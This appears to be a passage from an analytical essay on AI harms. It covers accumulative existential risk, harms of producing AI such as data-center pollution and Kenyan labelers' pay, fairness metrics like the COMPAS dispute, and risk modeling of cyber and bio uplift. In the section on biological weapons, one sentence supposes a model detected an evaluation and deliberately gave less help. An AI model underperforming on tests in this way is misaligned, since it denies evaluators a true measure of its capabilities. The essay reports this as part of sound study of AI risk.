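Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the harms that AI ethics studies with the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear. The conventional picture, which she calls decisive risk, is an abrupt disaster, typically caused by a superintelligent machine that escapes human control. In her alternative, accumulative risk, many smaller AI-driven disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The trigger distinguishes her hypothesis from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control of their future without any such collapse.

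The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disruption in one part spreads to connected parts and grows through feedback. For instance, governments that watch their citizens more closely may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance. Past a threshold, a small further disturbance can cause a sudden breakdown.

Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and each of ten separate harms lowers that limit by 5. The society would survive a shock of 60 after any one of the harms, but not after all ten, which lower the limit to 50. An analyst who assessed the harms one at a time would find no threat to survival. Removing one of the ten would not prevent the collapse either, since the limit would then be 55.

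Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

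She argues that if this could happen, separating social risks from existential ones is a mistake. She would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI systems and add a network of bodies that track how harms combine across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

The evidence so far consists mostly of analogies. Failures cascade through power grids and financial markets, and a local outbreak of COVID-19 became a global emergency within months. These cases show that disruption can spread, but not that AI's social harms are pushing the world toward a threshold. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where such a threshold might lie. She says researchers still need to build models of the feedback, test them against historical data and find early warning signs.

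She answers two objections. One is that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a collapse in one region could quickly become global. This is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but not necessarily a permanent one, and only a permanent collapse would be existential. Her weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, avoids this problem.

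The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could focus on critical thresholds and compounding effects. However, regulators can't monitor a threshold until somebody has worked out what to measure. Her argument is a good reason to do that research, but regulators can't yet use it to decide which harms to reduce first.

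Someone who favors the decisive picture could also point out that the story relies on more than ordinary social harms. It includes AI-designed pathogens and a cyberattack across three continents, which AI safety researchers already regard as potential catastrophes. The accumulated harms mainly explain why society fails to recover.

The hypothesis also connects the fields in a way that AI ethics researchers may not want. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, so a harm matters to this argument only to the extent that it weakens society as a whole. The screening model that shuts 300 people out of work might not weaken the city at all, but Young's objection to it would be just as strong.

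## Do the harms of producing AI count?

The screening model that shuts 300 people out of work harms them through its decisions. Making and running a model can also harm people who never use it or face its decisions, such as the workers who label its training data, the neighbors of the data center it runs in, and the artists whose pictures it was trained on. Whether these harms of production count as harms from AI depends on what one takes "AI" to include.

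If "AI" means a system and its behavior, the harms of producing it don't count. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful behavior by a machine-learning system, and low pay for the people who labeled its data isn't something the system does. Even Shelby and colleagues, who write from the ethics side and include environmental damage in their list of harms, define harm as resulting from a system's "deployment and operation", which mostly comes after the labeling. If "AI" means the whole enterprise of building and selling these systems, harms of production are central, because the people who work for the enterprise or live beside its power supply are among those it affects most directly.

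### Where the wider view came from

When Kate Crawford presented the distinction between allocative and representational harms in 2017, she was already working on something broader. In 2016 she and Vladan Joler had set out to draw everything needed to make an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. It took them two years to trace its parts back to the mines and smelters and forward to waste dumps in countries such as Ghana and Pakistan. In a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, Crawford said that looking at AI on this scale leads away from "very narrow accounts" of fairness and ethics.

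Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, applies the same approach to the whole industry. She describes AI as a technology of extraction that takes minerals from the earth, labor from low-wage workers, and data from what people do and say (see also the Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data*).

The word "extraction" suggests that the people who supply the raw material see little of the profit, which connects the subject to the critical wing's interest in power. But it covers three different things, each of which would need its own remedy. Mining uses up the ore, while copying a photograph leaves the photographer with the original, and a badly paid worker has a complaint about the terms of a contract.

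The other founding text, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), asks whether language models can be too big and urges researchers to consider environmental impact first. It cites an earlier study's estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tons a year for an average person. That figure is now out of date, but the paper's main argument is about who is harmed and who benefits, and doesn't depend on it. Climate change harms the poorest communities first, while the benefits of language technology go mainly to people who can afford the devices and speak a language variety the devices can handle. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, or flood victims in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when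 nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

The benefits are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The causal part of the argument is harder, because no single model's emissions make a noticeable difference to a flood in Sudan. One has to assess the emissions of many models together, as with the lists of male soccer players, and most of the world's emissions have nothing to do with AI.

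### Electricity in total and per query

AI's electricity use can look alarming in total but trivial per query. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that models energy demand, has estimated both. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that all data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects that they will consume about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA says this would raise their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%. The projection has barely changed from the agency's earlier figure of 945 TWh, as given in *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report.

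These totals include data centers that do ordinary computing. Consumption by AI-focused centers grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The IEA also expects data centers' emissions to reach around 350 million tons in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

The energy needed for a given AI task, by contrast, has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. But generating a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

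An invented example shows how both trends can hold at once. Suppose people make 1,000 text queries that use one unit of energy each, 1,000 units in total. A year later, a text query uses only 0.1 units, but ten of the 1,000 requests are for videos, which use a thousand times as much, or 100 units each. The total is now 990 × 0.1 + 10 × 100 = 1,099 units, so consumption has risen by about 10% although the energy per text query has fallen by 90%. A company that publishes only the energy use of a typical text query can therefore be accurate and still give a misleading impression, which is one reason the IEA wants fuller disclosure.

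The harm from AI's electricity and water use depends on the source as well as the amount, so totals don't measure it. A terawatt-hour from a wind farm does much less damage than one from a coal plant beside a town. Many data centers use water for cooling, and a liter matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Researchers have to study particular places to find out who is harmed.

### Who lives near the turbines

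Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, so some companies generate their own power on site. A fleet of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, powers Colossus 2, a data center owned by the AI company SpaceXAI. Mississippi classed the turbines as temporary, mobile equipment, which exempted them from the emission limits in a power plant's permit.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide above the site. For each hour of observation in 2026, they calculated the difference between the amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines and the amount 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared that difference with the same day and hour in the two previous years. From April to July, the local excess grew by about half of the area's earlier average. Among 656 urban locations in the United States,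 no other had seen such an anomalous rise in any year since 2020. The excess grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind of them. The two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the excess.

About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, which had no part in authorizing the fleet. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County, which includes Memphis.

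Qiang and colleagues also estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. The figure comes from an inventory of the turbines' emissions and a model of how nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles as they drift, not from a count of actual deaths. A second model gave 6.0 deaths, and using a newer estimate of how deadly the particles are raised the first model's result to 8.5.

Most of the estimated deaths occur outside the hotspot, so an analysis of only its neighborhoods would miss them. The particles take hours to form, so the model places only half of the deaths within about 150 kilometers of the site, and over 80% outside Mississippi. The estimate leaves out illnesses linked to nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma, which are more likely to affect the hotspot's residents. A count of expected deaths alone shows a small loss spread over many states and misses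 the concentrated burden on mostly Black neighborhoods.

Southaven is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how data centers usually affect their neighbors. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) describes a more mixed pattern, in which many of Houston's data centers stand next to communities that already suffer from industrial pollution, while others in the state cluster near residential areas in Plano and other cities around Dallas. Their diesel backup generators can worsen air quality in either place, particularly when there is little wind.

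### The workers who made ChatGPT safer

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled the passages by type of abuse, and OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such text. The detector became part of ChatGPT, where it could filter abusive replies before users saw them.

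*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several of the findings.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
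| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs, such as infrastructure and benefits. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. The evidence on pay is fairly strong, because Perrigo saw payslips. Four anonymous interviews can show that the work injured people, but not how many of the three dozen it injured or how badly. Finding that out would take larger studies with a comparison group. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compares 19 content moderators in the United States with 26 people in technology support or data labeling whose work wasn't expected to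 distress them. Groups this small can reveal only large differences, and about 80% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the comparison is a weak guide to conditions in Nairobi.

Outsourcing makes the facts harder to establish, since the records belong to the employers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) addresses this problem through the GDPR, the European data-protection law that entitles people to see the data organizations hold about them. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) uses a questionnaire to ask data workers how often they see graphic content and whether they have worked for a large technology company directly or only through intermediaries.

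Testing ChatGPT's replies would have shown only the detector's benefits, because the workers were harmed before there were any replies to test. Someone who added up all the harms might still prefer the detector to no detector, since more than a million people used ChatGPT in its first week and the work hurt at most a few dozen. But the labels would have been just as useful if the workers had read fewer passages a day, been able to refuse the worst ones and had good therapy. The extra harm they suffered without these protections did nothing for users. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama limited exposure and let workers opt out.

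The accounts of harm differ on this case. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and moved most of the workers to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". If a worker was better off on balance with the job than without it, the counterfactual account implies that ending the job harmed him, but the job itself didn't. On Shiffrin's account the job harmed him anyway, just as the falling gold harms the man who keeps it. A critic who accepts the counterfactual account can still say that OpenAI and Sama exploited him, which would wrong him even if he gained from the job.

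The choice of baseline also affects the remedy. Ending the contract stopped the exposure but cost the workers money. Better pay and conditions would have left them better off than either the job as it was or no job.

### Work taken without consent

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the use of artists' work as training data without their consent among the harms that AI safety should cover. They cite a 2023 report that illustrators were suing the makers of three image generators.

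An illustrator might complain that clients now use an image generator instead of hiring her. That harm comes from the finished system, so even a narrow definition of harm can include it. She might also complain that the developer copied her drawings without asking, which is an objection to how the system was produced.

If the developer copied the work of a million illustrators, leaving hers out would not have saved her any commissions, so the counterfactual account doesn't support the second complaint. Feinberg's account supports that complaint better if she has an interest in controlling how others use her work. Copyright law protects such an interest to some extent, but how far it limits training is disputed. If the interest is too weak for its violation to count as a harm, the developer may still have wronged her.

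The dispute also affects safety research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) links copyright conflicts to secrecy about training data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to examine models for safety.

### Why safety researchers leave these harms out

Some definitions of AI safety include harms of production. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers harms from AI's "development and deployment", and they say that evaluating a model's safety might include checking for harm to data workers or the environment during training. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered energy use and copyright, and the 2025 edition listed environmental and copyright risks as systemic. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) also treated environmental damage as a systemic risk in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*,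 written for a government-funded project in Germany that also covers existential risks.

The 2026 edition of the international report, by contrast, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It notes that the previous edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Its writers say they focused on the areas with the least scientific understanding and aim to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

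The most reasonable argument for leaving out harms of production is that other institutions already deal with them. Labor inspectors and environmental agencies have legal powers and expertise that people who test language models lack. But these institutions can leave gaps. The nearest recently active monitor for nitrogen dioxide was about 25 kilometers from the turbines, outside the hotspot, and Mississippi's regulators had authority over a fleet whose pollution mostly affected people in other states. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the pay and mental health care of workers in Kenya. Such gaps weaken the argument when a company uses it, because a company chooses its own contractors and power supply, though they don't show that AI safety researchers would do the regulators' job better.

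A second argument is that these harms are tiny compared with a catastrophe. The turbines' 4.4 deaths a year are far below the thousands that OpenAI's safety framework requires for severe harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes should have to compete on its merits instead of getting priority automatically. They suspect that it would not have more merit than other work, but they offer no evidence. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures would expect work on catastrophes to have far more merit.

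A better reply is that the two kinds of harm seldom compete for the same money. Nearly all the damage in Southaven comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting it to new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost over 30 years. This would add to the cost of generating power, so no safety laboratory would have to employ fewer researchers. In Nairobi, the contracts were worth about $200,000, which would have bought 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers $2 more an hour would have cost about $32,000, before any taxes.

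The result of the turbine calculation also depends heavily on the period and area that an analyst includes. The treatment no longer pays for itself if the analyst counts only the months that a turbine spends at one site, or only the damage inside Mississippi. The owner can then move the turbine to another site, where the same calculation would again find that the treatment isn't worth its cost.

The remaining argument is that harms of production aren't specific to AI. Sama also employed people to view videos of executions for Facebook, and a steelworks could run on the same turbines. But AI safety researchers worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are older than AI, because AI could make them easier or more frequent. By the same standard, a harm of production should count to the extent that AI adds to it. AI may account for little of the harm from a lithium mine, since the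 metal also goes into cars and phones, but it accounts for nearly all the harm from the passages that OpenAI sent to Nairobi, because workers read them to build part of ChatGPT.

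## How is each kind of harm measured?

Payslips show what the workers in Nairobi earned, and a satellite can detect pollution above a data center. Harm from a system's decisions is harder to observe, because an applicant the software rejects never gets the chance to show she could have done the job. Harm that a system might help someone cause in the future cannot be observed yet. AI ethics researchers therefore rely mostly on disparity metrics, which compare a system's outcomes or errors between groups. AI safety researchers test what a model can do, then estimate how often and how badly people could get hurt as a result.

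### Comparing groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. In *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to essentially three, which correspond roughly to demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. In the formulas below, P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and a and b are two groups of job applicants.

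Under demographic parity, a system selects the same share of each group:

**P(selected | a) = P(selected | b)**

Under equalized odds, it makes errors at the same rates in each group. It selects the same share of the qualified people in both groups, and the same share of the unqualified people:

**P(selected | qualified, a) = P(selected | qualified, b)**

**P(selected | unqualified, a) = P(selected | unqualified, b)**

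Calibration applies to systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being qualified, whichever group the person belongs to:

**P(qualified | score s, a) = P(qualified | score s, b) = s**

Barocas and colleagues warn that no single definition is enough to show that a system is fair, and that a system that satisfies one can still be blatantly unfair. Suppose a company reads men's applications carefully and interviews the best 20%, but picks 20% of the women by lottery. This process satisfies demographic parity, although many qualified women lose interviews to unqualified ones. A test for equalized odds would reveal the problem.

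The four-fifths rule is a rougher test from American employment law. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

**Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate ≥ 0.8**

An employer that selects 50% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. Failing doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The rule comes from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the Guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job.

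The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Its opinion doesn't bind the courts. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026. If that happens, testers could still use the ratio as a rule of thumb, but American employers would have less legal reason to care about the result.

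### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and some American courts consult it. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which the table calls a flag.

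| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged (false positive rate, FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag (false negative rate, FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended (positive predictive value, PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica had tested something close to equalized odds, while Northpointe had tested something close to calibration, since equal PPV is the counterpart of calibration for a yes-or-no flag.

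No change to the software could have fully satisfied both sides. The reason is arithmetic:

1. Out of N defendants, a share p reoffends, which makes pN people.
2. The tool catches all of these except the share it misses, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.
3. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for instance, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.
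4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs between them, so their false positive rates have to differ.

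In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in both.

| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

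The gap would close if the tool were adjusted to wrongly flag only 10% of non-reoffenders in the higher group too (50 people). But then 86% of the people flagged in that group (300 of 350) would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other. A judge who treated every flag alike would be too lenient with one group or too harsh with the other.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never wrongly flags anyone. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

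The identity also helps explain ProPublica's figures. The first factor is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even with equal PPV and FNR, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended. Most of the gap therefore follows from the base rates. That doesn't make it acceptable, and whoever uses such a tool has to decide on grounds other than statistics which inequality matters more.

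### What the published measures cover

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Nearly half of the measures are of fairness. The paper sorts the measures by the five types of harm in Shelby's earlier taxonomy.

| Type of harm | Measures | Example |
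|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | A limit on how much private information a model can leak |
| Social-system | 205 | How faithfully an explanation reflects what a model does |
| Allocative | 198 | The ratio of loan approvals between two groups |
| Representational | 104 | How closely a model associates a group with a stereotype |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | The difference in accuracy between groups |

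The totals make coverage look broader than it is. Every measure of social-system harm concerned either information (such as whether people can understand a system) or the environment, and none dealt with damage to culture, politics or the economy. No measure of interpersonal harm dealt with violence that technology makes easier. The boundaries between types are also unclear, since the same statistic can count as allocative in one paper and representational in another. Rismani and colleagues followed each paper's own description when assigning types.

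Most of the measures apply to a model or its output. None of the 104 representational measures covered how users interact with a system, so none could detect a change in how somebody thinks or feels, which Chien and Danks regard as the harm itself. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

They conclude that many of these measures detect hazards rather than harms. A gap in approval rates is a warning that a lender may be treating people unfairly, much as a model's skill at hacking is a warning that somebody may misuse it. AI ethics began with evidence about people AI systems had already hurt, but its standard metrics resemble AI safety tests more than that history suggests.

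A warning is useful only if someone knows when to act on it, but just 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. Perfect parity is rarely achievable, so practitioners use rules like the four-fifths rule instead. The surveyed papers predate most tests of today's general-purpose models, so these proportions may have changed.

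### How AI safety researchers get their probabilities

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe as directly as an approval rate, so safety researchers break it into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a scenario, such as criminals using a language model to attack small businesses. They estimate how often people would attempt it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. They first make these estimates for a world without AI, then estimate how much a model with a given test score would change each number.

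Many of the numbers come from experts, because data are scarce. The experts estimate each quantity, discuss their reasons and revise. Each gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the total each time, which produces a spread of possible results. Murray and colleagues also use language models as "experts". They designed the method for misuse and loss of control, and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labor market.

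Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this approach to compare the danger thresholds of different AI companies. Their measure is a form of expected loss from which they subtract the harm that would have happened anyway:

**Added harm = (attacks × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)**

They calculate this for ten kinds of cyberattack and add the results. Their main example assumes that any customer can use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

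| | Phishing and account theft | Ransomware against large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 80 million | 50,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $4 million |
| Annual harm without AI | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Extra attempts with AI | 16 million | 5,000 |
| Their chance of success | 12% | 60% |
| Added harm | $19.2 billion | $12 billion |

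The added harm across all ten totals $67.9 billion a year. The baseline is an earlier estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report.

Anterola and colleagues admit that their result looks more precise than it is. They chose the number of attacks, the success rates and the losses themselves, and adjusted the rows so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. They did not consult a panel of experts or simulate the uncertainty, both of which Murray and colleagues recommend. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders. If AI defenses prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

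Other assumptions lower the figure. The calculation for phishing covers only the 16 million extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing 80 million attempts also used the model and succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion (96 million × 0.12 × $10,000 − $80 billion) instead of $19.2 billion.

The model's test result has little influence on the total. The 60% for ransomware comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. For a model that never completes the simulation, Anterola and colleagues remove the two kinds of attack that depend on this result and still get a total of about $49.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm therefore comes from assumptions about ordinary fraud rather than from the advanced skill that the test measures.

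They use the calculation to support a weaker claim, that open public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even if the baseline is only $100 billion. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, which applies it to a single incident. The estimate adds up millions of small incidents, so a model could exceed $1 billion by this measure without ever causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

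Measuring harm in dollars also leaves out who bears it. A stolen $10,000 counts the same whether it is a family's entire savings or a small part of a rich person's. An analyst could correct for this, but would need data on the victims as well as the attacks.

### Why biological weapons get no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but don't calculate a result. For cybercrime, each term has some connection to recorded events, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that attempts per year are close to zero. Nobody has measured the chance of completing every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical.

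Researchers can still test parts of the process. Language models now do very well on questions about planning and known biology, but an attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and a means of delivery. The chance of success is the product of the chances at every stage. If there were three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, the chance of success would be 0.00005. A model that made the first stage certain would only double this to 0.0001. A model that also helped with the two hard stages could raise it far more.

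This is why a high score on a biology test is weak evidence about the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because automated laboratories and biological design software are making some of the hard stages easier. An attacker may also have several ways to get past a stage, which makes success more likely than it would be with only one.

Trials that cover more of the process give unclear results. In a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, teams with access to language models did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than teams with only the internet. Anthropic later ran trials in which people wrote laboratory protocols with and without its models. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus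 4.5. These trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. A model may also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing test is difficult enough for current models, independently validated and broad enough to cover every stage. They think any number for the risk would be indefensible until such a test exists or experts estimate each stage in a structured way. A missing number doesn't mean the risk is small, so an analyst who ranked dangers by estimated harm would have to avoid treating it as zero.

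### Asking experts about extinction

Researchers have even less to count when the danger is human extinction, so they ask people to estimate its probability. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the wording affected many answers.

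In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament that gave participants months to exchange arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. Either group could well answer differently now, after several more years of rapid progress in AI.

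Waiting until 2100 would not show whether the superforecasters or the specialists were right. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If it survived, that would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk, because they gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the specialists gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

Forecasters with good records have usually earned them on questions settled within months or a few years, so their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event many decades away. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to specialize in its dangers.

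The same difficulty affects risk models for smaller catastrophes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that an insurer can compare its flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't occurred. Waiting for them to occur would defeat the purpose of the models.

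Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. An analyst can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or test one component against data. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong. Using language models as experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

### Two hiring systems, measured both ways

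In a hiring example, both kinds of measurement can use the same data. Suppose 8,000 qualified people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply for interviews, and the employer can choose between two screening systems.

| Qualified people wrongly rejected | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (8,000) | 800 (10%) | 560 (7%) |
| Group B (2,000) | 200 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 |

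Someone using a disparity metric would compare the two groups' error rates. System 1 treats the groups equally. System 2 rejects qualified members of group B at more than twice the rate for group A, so it violates equalized odds.

The gap looks smaller under the four-fifths rule. System 2 accepts 85% of the qualified people in group B and 93% of those in group A, a ratio of 0.91, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. (An employer would normally apply the rule to all applicants, including unqualified ones.) The gap looks large if one compares rejections but small if one compares acceptances, so a company that wanted a clean audit would have an obvious reason to report acceptances.

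An analyst who minimizes expected loss and counts each wrongful rejection as 1 would compare the totals. The total is 1,000 for system 1 and 860 for system 2, so system 2 does less harm unless the analyst gives extra weight to losses in group B.

Subtracting a baseline, as Anterola and colleagues do, can hide the conflict completely. Suppose the employer's human screeners used to reject 12% of the qualified people in both groups, or 1,200 in all. Against that baseline, system 1 rejects 200 fewer qualified people and system 2 rejects 340 fewer, so system 2 looks like the bigger improvement. But system 2 rejects 300 qualified people from group B, while the human screeners rejected only 240. To notice this, an analyst would have to calculate the change for each group before adding the changes together.

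In practice, the employer wouldn't know any of the numbers in the table, because it never sees the rejected applicants at work. It could estimate these numbers by interviewing a random sample of the applicants each system rejected. Without a check like this, both the disparity and the total loss rest on guesses about who was qualified.

### Do the measurements track harm?

Disparity and injustice can each exist without the other. Software that detects breast cancer will flag far more women than men, which violates demographic parity, but nobody should want to correct it. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that is hard to understand or challenge. A court could even close the gap without helping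 anyone, by wrongly flagging more white defendants.

The data used to calculate a metric may themselves reflect injustice. Official records show whom the police arrested or charged, not everyone who broke the law. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates in those records are wrong, and so are the error rates researchers calculate from them.

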